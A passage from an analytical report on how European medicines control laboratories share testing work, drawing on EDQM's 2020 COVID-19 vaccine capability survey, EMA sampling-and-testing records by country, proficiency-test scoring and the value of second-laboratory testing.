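The new directive has a more formal procedure for inspections of factories and wholesalers. In the Council of the EU's text, a state can ask another to take over an inspection. The second state has ten days to answer and becomes responsible for the inspection if it accepts. A state that needs another's technical expertise can also request a joint inspection, and the other state must make reasonable efforts to agree, within its resources. The articles on supervision and batch control contain no such procedure for laboratory tests. A similar rule for laboratories would give a small state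 a right to a prompt answer, but it would not help if no laboratory had the necessary skill.

EDQM is more explicit about specialisation in its cosmetics network, which it set up in 2009 and which has more than 50 laboratories. According to EDQM's *Discover the OCCLs and their achievements*, each laboratory may specialise in certain sectors and run tests for laboratories in other countries. Members can also share equipment that only some of them own, and consult the network's specialists when they have trouble with a method. To join, a laboratory must have suitable rules for subcontracting some types of work.

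The cosmetics laboratories test products for market surveillance, so their work is more like testing tablets already in pharmacies than testing vaccines awaiting release. One laboratory can ask another for help directly, without a manufacturer choosing between them. EDQM says members may specialise, but it does not name a centre for hair dyes or sunscreens, or set a price for testing another country's samples.

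## A 2020 survey of which laboratories could run which vaccine tests

No published rule assigns specialisms to the laboratories, but in 2020 EDQM asked them which COVID-19 vaccine tests they could run. Its October list shows which of 12 laboratories could run, or were willing to learn, each of about 30 tests. Five offered to handle every type of vaccine on the list, and the other seven offered fewer types.

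### What EDQM asked

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would succeed, and some of the companies developing them had never sold a vaccine in Europe. According to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *COVID-19 Vaccine Batch Release by EU Medicines Control Laboratories* (2023), the network told manufacturers which test methods its laboratories offered so that each vaccine could go to a suitable laboratory. EDQM sent a first list to the known manufacturers and their trade association in July 2020 and had revised it by October.

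In the survey, EDQM mainly asked each laboratory which of six types of vaccine it might be able to release and which test methods it could offer. The list of methods was based on what manufacturers and authorities had said about their plans for testing the new vaccines.

EDQM listed a laboratory beside a method if the laboratory already had the competence or was prepared to acquire it, and did not mark which. The list therefore does not distinguish a laboratory that ran a test every week from one that would first have to buy the instrument. *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* reports that in many cases laboratories did have to buy new equipment for these vaccines. Each count below is therefore an upper limit on the number of laboratories that already had the competence in October 2020.

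The answers are also only a rough guide, because EDQM gave the laboratories very general descriptions of the tests. It warned companies that a laboratory would need full details before it could commit itself. Nobody sent out samples to check the answers.

The 12 laboratories were a minority of Europe's control laboratories. Ten were in the European Economic Area, which had 51 control laboratories by 2025, and the other two were in Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Denmark's laboratory was not among the 12, although it has a biological team.

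### Coverage by type of vaccine

| Vaccine type | What the vaccine contains | Number of laboratories | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein subunit | A purified viral protein | 12 | All |
| mRNA | Instructions for cells to make the protein | 11 | All except Poland |
| Non-replicating viral vector | A carrier virus that delivers a gene but cannot multiply | 7 | Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, UK |
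| Live attenuated | A weakened form of the virus | 7 | The same seven |
| Replicating viral vector | A carrier virus that can multiply | 6 | The same seven except Italy |
| DNA | A ring of DNA carrying the gene | 5 | Austria, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK |

The largest drop comes between mRNA vaccines and those that contain a virus able to enter cells. A laboratory testing the latter usually has to grow cells, infect them and measure the infection. It may also need permission to handle genetically modified organisms, so EDQM asked how long getting permission would take. Poland's laboratory could start immediately, Germany's needed at least six weeks and Italy's needed two months. Norway's was still discussing the matter, and EDQM gave no entry for Bulgaria's.

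Permits cannot be the whole explanation, since Poland had the quickest answer and offered to test only protein vaccines. They may matter more for Norway, whose laboratory listed several tests on live virus but none of the vaccine types that contain it.

The table shows a hierarchy of laboratories rather than the kind of specialisation Olson and Zeckhauser suggested for NATO's armies and navies, under which Bulgaria might handle one type of vaccine and Austria another. At least ten other laboratories offered each type that a narrow laboratory did. For new vaccines, the narrow laboratories therefore needed the broad ones much more than the broad ones needed them. The position could be quite different for tablets or veterinary medicines, which the survey did not cover.

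Every type had at least five laboratories, more than the two that EDQM recommends for each product. The UK laboratory, which was on all six lists, later left the system of mutual recognition, leaving at least four for each type. EDQM had already advised companies to include a laboratory in a remaining EU state.

The survey was a less successful guide to which skills the network would need. By July 2022 the EU had authorised six COVID-19 vaccines: two mRNA vaccines, two non-replicating vector vaccines, one protein vaccine and one inactivated virus vaccine, a type EDQM had not included in the survey. None was a DNA, live attenuated or replicating vector vaccine, so the network had not needed two of the scarcest skills in the table.

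### Coverage by technique

EDQM listed 12 methods for checking a vaccine's identity and 20 for measuring its potency or content. Two methods appear in both lists, so the lists contain 30 different methods. EDQM separately recorded that all the laboratories could test for bacterial endotoxins. This is unsurprising, because the test applies to all kinds of injections and the European Pharmacopoeia sets out a standard method.

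All 12 laboratories also offered two of the listed methods. One was a form of ELISA, the antibody test described earlier. The other measures how much ultraviolet light a sample absorbs. Genetic material absorbs most strongly at a wavelength of about 260 nanometres and protein at about 280, so the ratio of the two readings gives a quick idea of how much of each is present. The instrument is cheap and most chemistry laboratories have one.

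Most types of chromatography were nearly as common, each available at 10 or 11 laboratories. Analysts who test tablets already know how to run the equipment, though vaccines need different columns and conditions. Nine laboratories offered PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect.

Seven laboratories offered a potency test by flow cytometry. As in Austria's test of an mRNA vaccine, living cells first make the viral protein. Analysts then attach a fluorescent antibody to the protein, and an instrument passes the cells through a laser beam one at a time and counts those that glow. The laboratory needs an expensive instrument, healthy cells in culture, and staff who can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak vaccine or a problem with the cells.

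Only four laboratories (in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK) listed a high-throughput infectivity test. In an infectivity test, staff add a series of dilutions of the virus to many small cell cultures to find how far it can be diluted before it stops infecting them. A high-throughput version uses automation to run far more cultures at once. The equipment would suit a laboratory that expects hundreds of batches, but there is little reason to buy it for ten.

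The count of four laboratories is probably too low, because EDQM noted that it had too little information about this technique and might add more laboratories later. Nine laboratories offered a conventional infectivity test designed for measles virus, so more laboratories had the underlying skill than offered the automated version.

The rarest method was a biosensor test, which only Austria and Italy offered. The analyst dips a coated glass fibre into the sample. As the vaccine protein sticks to the coating, the layer on the tip thickens and changes how light reflects from it, so the instrument can follow the binding from second to second. An ordinary ELISA shows only how much protein has stuck by the end. The biosensor test requires a dedicated instrument, and ELISA was presumably enough for most laboratories.

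A company whose vaccine depended on the biosensor could have followed the advice about backup only by using both Austria and Italy, and if either had withdrawn, there would have been no replacement on the list. EDQM's October version also updated the biosensor entry from the 15 September version, so the information had gone out of date in one month.

### A broad laboratory and a narrow one

The next table counts, for each country's laboratory, the vaccine types and the rows of methods in which it appears.

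| Laboratory | Vaccine types (of 6) | Method rows (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 6 | 31 |
| Germany | 6 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 30 |
| Italy | 4 | 30 |
| France | 6 | 27 |
| Belgium | 5 | 27 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 26 |
| Norway | 2 | 24 |
| Switzerland | 2 | 15 |
| Czechia | 2 | 10 |
| Poland | 1 | 9 |
| Bulgaria | 2 | 5 |

Eight laboratories appear in at least 24 rows of methods and the other four in 15 or fewer. Size does not fully explain the gap. Norway's laboratory has only 22 staff but offered far more of these methods than Switzerland's, which analyses hundreds of batches of immunoglobulin a year. A laboratory can do a lot of highly skilled work on blood products and still have little use for a test of viral infectivity.

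Austria's laboratory lacked only the high-throughput infectivity test. Bulgaria's offered mainly chemical methods (three kinds of chromatography and ultraviolet measurement), plus one form of ELISA, an antibody-based test. It listed no PCR and no test on living cells.

Bulgaria nevertheless appears among the 11 laboratories that might release an mRNA vaccine. EDQM made this depend on the methods involved, which could rule out more than half of them. For the tests in the mRNA guideline, a manufacturer might check identity by a form of PCR that starts from RNA, potency by flow cytometry, and integrity by capillary electrophoresis, which pulls the RNA through a thin tube so that broken pieces separate by size. Eight of the 11 laboratories listed the PCR method, six of those also listed flow cytometry, and five listed all three methods (Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the UK). Bulgaria listed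 none of them.

Ten of the 12 laboratories could have tested a simpler product, such as a protein vaccine that needed only the two most widely available forms of ELISA and one common type of chromatography. Bulgaria still could not have tested it, because it offered only one of the two forms of ELISA.

A laboratory cannot leave out a test it is unable to run, because the batch certificate states that the laboratory has tested the batch according to the network's guideline. If Bulgaria issued a certificate after only four of the five tests, Ireland or Italy would have to accept a batch that nobody had independently checked for the fifth property.

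The procedure also does not provide for several narrow laboratories to share the tests on one finished batch. A company is supposed to send each batch to only one laboratory. Combining laboratories would fill some gaps, since Poland offered genetic tests but no chromatography, and Czechia offered chromatography but no PCR. Together with Switzerland and Bulgaria, they covered 22 of the 32 rows. But each of those 22 methods was already available at at least five of the eight broader laboratories.

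The EDQM procedure allows laboratories to divide work by stage of production in a few cases. For example, a laboratory can issue a separate certificate for a plasma pool or for certain vaccine ingredients before they are combined. Since 2024, laboratories have also been able to do this for some components of blood products. One laboratory could then examine the component and another the finished medicine, so a laboratory that specialises in the first task would not need the methods for the second.

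A narrow laboratory has other ways to contribute. It can release products for which it can run every test, leaving the broad laboratories more time for the difficult ones. It can also test a single property of a vaccine already on the market, since the full list of tests is no longer required at that stage. Finally, it can learn a method it lacks. A method transfer may be justified when only one test out of four is missing, especially if several products use that test, but Bulgaria would have had to set up PCR, cell culture and flow cytometry almost from scratch to release the mRNA vaccine in the example.

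EDQM did not publish how many batches each laboratory could handle or how quickly it could deliver results. Austria could run 29 different methods, but it might have had enough staff for 500 batches a year or for 50. A company with a single product would probably care more about that capacity than about the 25 or so methods it did not need.

### Later lists

EDQM kept the COVID-19 list going after October 2020 and last updated it in June 2021. In 2024 it turned the pandemic guidelines for these vaccines into regular ones, so they are now part of the ordinary batch release system.

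EDQM does not publish its general list for human vaccines and blood products, and manufacturers have to request it. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the counts above for a later year or check whether Bulgaria has since added PCR. A health ministry deciding whether to close a laboratory's vaccine section would also want to know which other laboratories could do the work, but it could presumably ask its own laboratory, which belongs to the network.

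EDQM's web page on batch release of veterinary vaccines, *Guidelines for EU OCABR for IVMPs*, links to a public list of laboratories "able to provide" certificates, updated in February 2024. That wording sounds stricter than the 2020 survey, which included laboratories that were only willing to learn. It is also firmer than the wording for the human list, which covers laboratories that "may be in a position" to provide certificates. EDQM still advises companies to check with the laboratories directly, as it does for human medicines.

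The veterinary list has a narrower purpose, because only products on a restricted list are eligible for this kind of testing. For those products, each company chooses the country where it obtains its certificate, says ANSES, the French agency responsible for veterinary medicines. In Germany, a company with a certificate from another state's laboratory submits it with the batch records, and the authority decides within seven working days whether the batch meets the German authorisation, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Experimental Testing*.

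The World Health Organization publishes a list of the laboratories it pays to test vaccines on its behalf. In the June 2021 version (WHO, 2021), Belgium's laboratory has a long entry that includes potency tests for diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and hepatitis A vaccines. Austria's entry consists only of reporting batch release data for cholera vaccine, although eight months earlier its laboratory had offered all but one of the methods in EDQM's survey. WHO's list covers the work each laboratory has agreed to do for WHO, so it is better evidence than the survey that a laboratory really does that work, but it gives little evidence of what else the laboratory can do.

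Such lists also go out of date when the required tests change. For decades, laboratories checked some injected products for fever-causing contamination by injecting them into rabbits and taking the animals' temperature. The European Pharmaceutical Review reports that EDQM has removed references to this test from 20 guidelines, 19 of them for batch release. Laboratories that never kept rabbits are now qualified to release products they previously could not, so keeping rabbits for this test is no longer a specialism.

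## Records of which countries did the testing

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) pays for a yearly programme of tests on centrally authorised medicines. Unlike the 2020 survey, which asked laboratories what they could do, EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* gives the number of these tests that each country's laboratories ran from 1998 to 2017. Germany, France, the UK, Denmark, Sweden, Portugal and Finland ran 58% of them, though none of the last four has more than 11 million people. Italy and Spain together ran fewer tests than Finland.

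### How a medicine reaches a laboratory

At first, EMA put each new medicine on the list three years after its authorisation. The number of authorised medicines kept growing while testing resources stayed about the same, so since 2009 EMA has chosen medicines by risk. For example, it looks for medicines that break down easily, are complicated to make, or have a small gap between an effective dose and a harmful one. EMA's scientific committees approve the list, which leaves out human vaccines and blood products that go through official batch release.

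EDQM then chooses the countries, usually three for each medicine, where inspectors will take samples. It considers climate and sales, and tries to share the work equally. The inspectors in each country take packs from a single batch, so the laboratory normally receives three batches. Inspectors are supposed to take the packs as close to the patient as possible, but most samples come from wholesalers' or manufacturers' warehouses.

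EMA's *Sampling and testing* lists competency, expertise and equipment as the grounds for choosing between the laboratories that volunteer. EDQM's *Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* (2018) gives more detailed criteria for biosimilars, which are medicines highly similar to a biological medicine already on the market. The lead laboratory should ideally have tested the product before, assessed the company's application, or helped to develop the European Pharmacopoeia's standard for the molecule. It should also be able to run most or all of the tests. Where possible, EDQM rotates the work to distribute it fairly. Most of these criteria favour laboratories with experience, so a laboratory that starts testing a type of product early has a good chance of keeping that work.

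A chemical medicine normally goes to one laboratory and a biological medicine to two. A laboratory has 40 working days to test a chemical medicine and 65 to test other types.

EMA pays for this out of the annual fees companies pay to keep their authorisations. The Czech laboratory's contract, EDQM's *Centrally Authorised Medicinal Products Product Testing Framework Co-operation Agreement*, lists the rates for 2019 to 2024. The laboratory received €2,900 for each chemical medicine and €6,600 for each biological one, and could claim up to €1,700 or €3,400 more for exceptional costs such as special reagents. EDQM paid only after receiving an acceptable report and could withhold up to half the fee if the report was late or poor. Either side could end the contract with two months' notice, much less time than another laboratory would need to learn a difficult method.

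The contract also allowed the laboratory to subcontract individual tests only in exceptional cases and with EDQM's approval. A laboratory that could run only some of the tests therefore could not accept a medicine and routinely send the rest elsewhere, which is another advantage for laboratories that can run them all.

### Twenty years of testing by country

EMA counts testing operations. An operation is the testing of one product in one form and one strength, so a tablet sold in two strengths counts twice. The yearly figures for the regular programme, which excludes the separate campaigns on generic medicines, add up to 1,172 operations in 28 countries. The table shows 15 of those countries, with their rounded 2017 populations.

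| Country | Population (millions) | Operations, 1998–2017 | Operations, 2005–2017 | Operations per million people, 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.5 | 150 | 100 | 1.2 |
| France | 67 | 142 | 87 | 1.3 |
| Denmark | 5.7 | 84 | 50 | 9 |
| Sweden | 10 | 80 | 48 | 5 |
| Portugal | 10.3 | 77 | 50 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | 75 | 39 | 0.6 |
| Finland | 5.5 | 69 | 43 | 8 |
| Norway | 5.3 | 47 | 34 | 6 |
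| Hungary | 9.8 | 38 | 37 | 4 |
| Italy | 60.6 | 31 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Poland | 38 | 31 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Spain | 46.5 | 22 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.6 | 17 | 10 | 17 |
| Cyprus | 0.85 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Estonia | 1.3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

The totals for the whole period are unfair to countries that joined the EU later. Ten states joined in May 2004, and nine of them had laboratories that could take part. Six of the nine carried out one operation each that year, and the others started in 2005 or 2006. Counting from 2005 gives all of them the same 13 yearly programmes as the older members.

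This greatly changes some of the comparisons. Hungary's total is about half the UK's for the full period but nearly equal to it from 2005. Poland and Italy have the same total over 20 years, but Poland did 50% more than Italy once both could take part. Cyprus did more than Spain. Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 and had 12 and 6 operations by 2017, while Croatia, which joined in 2013, had 5.

New laboratories also spread the work more widely. The seven countries with the highest totals did 69% of the testing up to 2004 and 53% from 2005. The nine laboratories from the 2004 enlargement did 21% of the testing in the later period.

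Even after adjusting for membership, countries' shares of testing did not match their shares of population. The six largest states (Germany, France, the UK, Italy, Spain and Poland) had about 70% of the population of the participating countries but did 36% of the testing from 2005. Denmark, Finland, Portugal and Sweden had about 6% of the population and did 24%. Larger countries still tended to do more testing. Among the 25 countries that could take part throughout those 13 years, the rank correlation between population and operations is about 0.5, mostly because Germany and France are at the top and several very small states are near the bottom.

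The figures per million people make the smallest states look more active than they are, since even one operation a year is a high rate for a population as small as Luxembourg's. EMA says it tries to involve as many laboratories as possible, and many countries seem to have done only about one operation a year. In 2017, 14 of the 28 countries did exactly one, including small countries such as Cyprus and Estonia and large ones such as Italy, Spain and the UK.

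The large states did less than their share of the testing, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances would predict that they do more and that small states rely on them. The fees probably explain part of this, because a laboratory that volunteers gets some of its costs back. Volunteering also gives a laboratory practice, and EDQM's *The advantages and benefits of the CAP surveillance project* (2013) argues that the programme keeps laboratories competent in new and sophisticated methods. That would matter more to a small country with an ambitious laboratory than to a country with plenty of complex products of its own to test.

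Some countries that did little testing still took many samples for the programme. EMA's *Ten Years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* (2008) also counts the samples that each country's inspectors took up to 2007. Italy took 63 and Spain 61, close to Germany's 66, but Italy ran 20 testing operations in those years and Spain 13, against Germany's 76. Denmark took 43 samples and ran 47 operations. Even Malta and Iceland, which have no laboratory, took some samples. Sampling is spread much more evenly than testing because EDQM deliberately distributes it, while testing depends on who volunteers.

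A laboratory with low figures may still have been skilled. Italy offered nearly every method in the 2020 vaccine survey, while Denmark, Sweden, Portugal and Finland did not appear in it. Italy's specialists may have spent their time on batch release, which these figures leave out. A ranking of laboratories based only on these figures or only on the survey would be badly wrong about Italy or Denmark.

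The two EMA reports give slightly different figures for the early years. The 2008 report lists 583 operations up to 2007, and the later one lists 574. Two of the nine operations missing from the later report come from laboratories outside the European Economic Area, and most of the rest concern Estonia and Greece in 2005. The difference hardly affects the overall pattern, but the older figures would raise Estonia's total from 12 to 16.

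### Several versions of one molecule

Several companies may sell their own generic versions of a medicine, all with the same active ingredient as the original. In 2011 EMA tried testing all the centrally authorised generic versions of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in one campaign. Inspectors in 12 countries took samples and three laboratories tested them. EMA judged the campaign a success, and from 2014 it ran two like it each year.

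| Year | Molecule | Testing operations by country |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Clopidogrel | France 6, Luxembourg 4, Germany 3 |
| 2014 | Pramipexole | France 3, Norway 3 |
| 2014 | Telmisartan | Germany 5, Estonia 3 |
| 2015 | Irbesartan | Spain 4, UK 2 |
| 2015 | Temozolomide | France 4, Hungary 4 |
| 2016 | Repaglinide | France 4, Estonia 3 |
| 2016 | Leflunomide | Austria 3, UK 3 |
| 2017 | Zoledronic acid | Germany 4, Portugal 4 |
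| 2017 | Meloxicam | Czechia 7, France 7 |

In the regular programme, a laboratory must set up a particular company's methods, perhaps for a single product. The laboratories in a generics campaign use a common protocol that works for every version of the medicine and can combine methods from the European Pharmacopoeia, the companies and the laboratories themselves. Once a laboratory has the protocol running, each further version takes little preparation. If a version fails, the Czech contract provides for a retest with the company's own method, in case the common method is at fault.

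This suits small laboratories well. Estonia's laboratory did six operations in two campaigns, half as many as it did in the regular programme over 12 years. Luxembourg's did four of the 13 operations on clopidogrel, more than Germany's. But the small laboratories rarely worked without a large partner. A French or German laboratory took part in seven of the nine campaigns, and France did 24 of the 76 operations.

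The arrangement is also cheaper for EMA. At the rates for 2019 to 2024, a laboratory earned €6,000 for a whole generics campaign, however many versions it tested. Testing seven chemical medicines in the regular programme would have earned it €20,300.

Both campaigns in 2017 led to the recall of a batch. One version of zoledronic acid, which slows bone loss, contained too much of an unknown impurity. The investigation found that medicines had contaminated one another at the factory, affecting several products. The other recalled medicine, a version of the anti-inflammatory meloxicam, had an acidity outside the specification. EMA does not identify the laboratory that found either defect.

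Over the 20 years, the programme's tests led to only two other recalls, of a growth hormone in 2006 and a veterinary antibiotic in 2009. The generics campaigns therefore led to two of the four recalls, although they covered only 64 of the 778 products on the yearly lists, counting retests. Four recalls are too few to show that generics are worse or that the campaigns find defects better. Still, an impurity in only one version should be easier to notice when the same analysts test every version by the same method.

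### Nine results for every test

The larger scheme for medicines authorised in several states is also voluntary, and the published figures do not show how much testing each country does. Laboratories entered 996 test reports in its database in 2015, up from 987 in 2014, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing*. The article also reports that between 2002 and 2015, a state that tested one product received results for nine others, on average, from other states. EDQM often uses this figure to show the value of sharing, and its *MRP/DCP Post-Marketing Surveillance Scheme* still gives the same ratio, based on all finished projects in the database.

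The average is a poor measure of how evenly states divide the work. Suppose ten states all sell the same 100 medicines, and the laboratories test each medicine once. If every state tests ten, each receives 90 results from the others, or nine for every test of its own. If instead one state tests 30, another tests two and a third tests none, the first receives 70 results, about 2.3 per test, the second receives 98, or 49 per test, and the third receives all 100.

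The overall average is nine however the laboratories divide the tests. Each of the 100 results goes to nine other states, so the states receive 900 results between them. If EDQM calculates its figure this way, nine is the average number of other participating states where a tested medicine is on sale. The figure would not fall if half the laboratories stopped testing and the others made up the difference.

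In some respects, a result in the database is also less useful to a laboratory than a test of its own. The other laboratory may have tested a different batch, or only the properties that its own authority was worried about. The figure counts all the results a state has access to, whether or not anybody there reads them. The ratio supports EDQM's main claim, that a laboratory has access to far more results than it could produce, but it doesn't show who pays for them.

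### More recent volumes

The scheme for medicines authorised in several states has kept growing. It had roughly 1,300 projects in 2023, about 30% more than the number of reports in 2015. The database grew from some 7,300 records at the end of 2015 to more than 17,800 at the end of 2023, and the number of laboratories that had ever contributed rose from 34 to 37. EDQM's web page for the scheme puts the number of laboratories active in 2023 at 25, while its annual report, *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, puts it at 28. On either count, only about half the laboratories in the European Economic Area reported a test that year.

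Much of this work is on familiar tablets. The molecules that laboratories tested most often in 2023 included rosuvastatin and atorvastatin for high cholesterol, and amlodipine and ramipril for high blood pressure. Any laboratory with a good chromatography group could test most of them, so the scheme saves a lot of repeated work but is weaker evidence that states can rely on one another for rare skills.

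The regular part of the programme for centrally authorised medicines has hardly grown. EMA tested 39 products in 2017, and 44 were on the list for 2023. EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme* reports that laboratories also ran three generics campaigns in 2023 instead of two, and finished projects on biosimilar versions of etanercept and rituximab. They also checked the authenticity of three medicines that traders had bought in one EU country to sell in another. By the end of 2023, only one product had failed.

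Far fewer figures are available for 2024 and 2025. EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, its account of 2025, mentions the programme but doesn't give the number of products tested or a breakdown by country. It reports recalls of 11 centrally authorised medicines that year, and between nine and 11 in each of the four years before. Since the programme's tests led to only four recalls in its first 20 years, most defects are probably found in other ways, such as through reports from the manufacturers, which have a duty to disclose them.

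### What the counts leave out

A testing operation can be a simple check on a tablet or months of work on an antibody. Testing led to technical or regulatory problems for 9% of the properties checked in chemical medicines, 18% in human biological medicines and 25% in veterinary vaccines and similar products. EMA attributes the higher figures to more complex products and methods, and laboratories told it that the written methods for veterinary products were often less detailed. A country that took five veterinary vaccines would have had a much harder year than one that took five tablets, but the two would look the same in the table. EMA gives yearly totals for each product type and each country, but not for each combination of the two.

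The counts also don't show differences between laboratories within a country. In 2012, testing operations took place in 26 countries, but EMA (2013) put the number of laboratories involved at 34. Germany's 150 operations may not all have been done by a single institute with very broad capabilities.

Cost is even harder to work out from these records. They show the fees EMA paid, but nobody has published what the laboratories spent. The same fee buys more of an analyst's time in Hungary than in Denmark. If the fee covers most of the cost in one country and a third of it in another, two states with equal totals contribute very different amounts.

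Some testing happens outside the yearly list. EMA's *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (2024) lets the experts assessing a new medicine request laboratory tests before its approval and choose the laboratory. A country whose experts lead many assessments might do a fair amount of testing that doesn't appear in the table.

The largest gap in the records is the testing that no laboratory did. The laboratories help to draw up the list of products for testing, so a product that none of them wants to test may never be listed and would then not appear in the totals. EDQM's 2013 paper acknowledged that the network had limited capacity for testing veterinary vaccines and radiopharmaceuticals, and that surveillance of both was weaker as a result. EMA's breakdown by form includes only four radiopharmaceuticals among about 550 products tested over 20 years, not counting retests, even though Denmark's laboratory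 could still test radiopharmaceuticals at that time.

EMA said in its 20-year report that the number of biological medicines tested each year was "too low" and had not increased since 1999, although it had authorised more and more of them. Laboratories usually tested 15 to 20 a year, including insulins, which EMA described as the limit of the network's capacity. It planned to change the testing scheme to cover more products. In 2023 the regular programme included 17 human biological medicines.

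## Studies of whether laboratories get the same results

A state can safely rely on a foreign laboratory only if that laboratory gets the same results as a competent laboratory at home would. To check this, laboratories have to test the same material and compare their results, because records of who tested which products don't show whether laboratories would get the same results.

### How a proficiency test works

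EDQM sends out the samples for the network's proficiency tests, which are free for members. According to EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network*, the testing scheme's main aim is to ensure that members' results are comparable and their performance does not decline.

The organiser usually gives each laboratory a z score:

z = (laboratory result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the exercise

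The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation sets how much disagreement counts as normal. The leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment*, from Eurachem, a European association of analytical laboratories, gives the conventional limits. A score of up to 2 in either direction is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

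Suppose the assigned value for a tablet is 50.0 mg of active ingredient and the standard deviation is 0.5 mg. A laboratory that reports 50.6 mg scores 1.2 and passes. A result of 48.8 mg scores −2.4, which is a warning, and a result of 51.7 mg scores 3.4, which is a fail.

These scores depend heavily on the organiser's choices. If the standard deviation were 1.0 mg, all three laboratories would pass. An organiser who bases the standard deviation on the spread of the participants' results therefore makes it easier for a group that agrees poorly to pass.

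The assigned value can also be wrong. Sometimes the organiser knows it independently, for instance because they weighed the ingredient into the sample. Otherwise the organiser calculates it from the participants' results, and if most participants make the same mistake, a laboratory that measured correctly gets a bad score.

A consensus value from few laboratories is also less certain. By the usual formula, its uncertainty is 1.25 times the spread of the results divided by the square root of the number of laboratories, or 13% of the spread with 95 laboratories, 27% with 21 and 38% with 11. Eurachem advises organisers to use a modified score once the uncertainty exceeds 30% of the standard deviation for the exercise. The modified score adds the uncertainty to the denominator, so a laboratory's result has to be further from the consensus before it fails.

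### What the exercises cover

In 2023 EDQM offered six exercises on physical and chemical methods, including liquid chromatography, titration and tests of how fast tablets dissolve. An average of 95 laboratories took part in each. The network has fewer than 70 members, so at least a quarter of the participants must have come from outside it, such as from companies, universities and hospital pharmacies.

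The five biological exercises averaged only 21 participants. Three were on finding viral genetic material in plasma pools, one on the potency of influenza vaccine, and one on the potency of a clotting factor. A laboratory that never tests plasma has no reason to join an exercise on it, so the lower numbers partly reflect how laboratories divide the work.

Proficiency tests give the weakest evidence where states depend on one another most, because few laboratories run the test. An outlier is easy to spot among 95 laboratories, but only Austria and Italy offered the biosensor test in the 2020 vaccine survey. If their results had differed, a proficiency test between the two could not have shown which was wrong. The organiser would have needed a material with an independently known value, or company laboratories to take part.

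Participants also know that they are being assessed and may give the sample to their best analyst. EDQM's exercises cover basic methods, so a good score in liquid chromatography is encouraging but does not guarantee that the laboratory can run a particular manufacturer's method for a difficult product.

EDQM's account of the 2023 programme lists the subjects and the average numbers of participants, but not the scores. Individual laboratories sometimes publish their own scores. The Danish Medicines Agency reports that its laboratory had satisfactory results in all six of the numbered exercises it joined in 2025. In another exercise, on particle contamination, the laboratory's first result was out of range, and it obtained an acceptable result after investigating. The first result would matter more to a state that relied on the laboratory, because an ordinary sample has no assigned value to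 reveal a mistake.

### Identifying an unknown product

Since the early 2000s, many control laboratories have spent less time on planned surveillance and more on testing suspicious products for police, customs and courts. EDQM's *Testing falsified illegal medicines* gives the example of a white powder that police have confiscated. The analyst doesn't know what to look for, so choosing the right method matters as much as carrying it out well.

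Twenty-eight laboratories took part in a 2025 exercise to test this skill. Each received a vial containing four tablets and had to identify the substance in them by any method it chose. Laboratories could also report its amount, with an estimate of their measurement uncertainty.

The Danish laboratory identified the substance as doxycycline, an antibiotic, using a mass spectrometer. It measured the amount by a different method and came within 10% of the consensus value, which counted as satisfactory. The results of the other 27 laboratories do not appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether they all recognised doxycycline or how far apart their measurements were.

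Doxycycline is also a common medicine, and the Danish laboratory used a targeted screen, which looks for substances on a list, so an unfamiliar molecule would have been harder to identify. In the laboratory's newer screen for semaglutide, the weight-loss and diabetes drug, and similar molecules, the analyst compares the substance with a genuine sample. The comparison covers the time the substance takes to pass through the column and its mass, to within ten parts per million, in at least three electrically charged forms. Without a genuine sample, the laboratory can report an identification only as the most likely one.

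No one seems to have published the results of these exercises by laboratory size or experience. This is a serious gap, because a small state deciding whether to keep a test would want to know whether laboratories that rarely run it do worse. EDQM presumably has the scores and could publish such a comparison without naming the laboratories. The comparison would need to include how often each laboratory runs the method, since a unit of ten people that measures clotting factors every week may well do better than an institute of 200 that does so twice a year.

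Accreditation is based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which covers areas such as staff competence, equipment and records. All the network's members complied with the 2017 version by early 2021, according to EDQM's *OMCL Annual Meeting 2021* (2021). Experts from other members check compliance in peer audits, of which there were 16 in 2023 and 239 since 1997. EDQM treats compliance as a condition for members to recognise one another's results. An audit can show that a laboratory is well run, but laboratories still need to compare their results on the same sample.

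### One laboratory or two

In the programme for centrally authorised medicines, one laboratory tests each chemical medicine and two test most biological ones. EMA explains that the second laboratory was originally meant to give members confidence in one another's results. Members later valued it as a cross-check, since the methods for biological medicines are more complicated and their results vary more.

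Insulins are an exception. They are biological medicines, but experience showed that one laboratory was enough. The number of laboratories needed therefore depends on how reliable the methods are as well as on whether the medicine is biological.

The more a test's results vary, the more a second laboratory can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a batch is five percentage points below the minimum strength, and a laboratory's results for a cell-based potency test have a standard deviation of ten points. The laboratory will wrongly pass the batch 31% of the time. If two laboratories test it and their errors are independent, both will pass it less than 10% of the time. With chromatography, the standard deviation might be one point. One laboratory would then almost never pass the batch, so a second would add practically nothing.

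The two laboratories' errors will not be fully independent, because both use the manufacturer's method and reference material. But the laboratories have different analysts, instruments and cell cultures, which would not be the case if one laboratory ran the test twice.

The second test uses scarce capacity. EMA put the network's limit at 15 to 20 biological medicines a year, and the network might test nearly twice as many if each went to only one laboratory. Suppose that one product in 20 is defective in the way described above. If 20 products a year each go to two laboratories, the laboratories will find 0.9 defective products on average. If they test 40 products once each, they will find 1.4.

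On these assumptions, testing more products always finds more defects than testing the same products twice, however reliable the test is. Using a second laboratory therefore needs a different justification, and there are three reasonable candidates.

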